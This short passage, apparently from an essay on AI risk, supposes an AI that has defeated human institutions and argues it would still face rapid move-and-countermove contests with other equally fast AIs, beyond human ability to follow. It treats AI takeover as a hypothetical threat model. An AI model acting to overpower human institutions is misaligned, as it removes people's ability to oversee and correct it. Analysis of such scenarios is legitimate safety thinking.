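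An AI that defeated human institutions would still face cycles of move and countermove if other AIs of similar speed remained. They could answer its moves as quickly as it answered theirs, at a pace that people could no longer follow.
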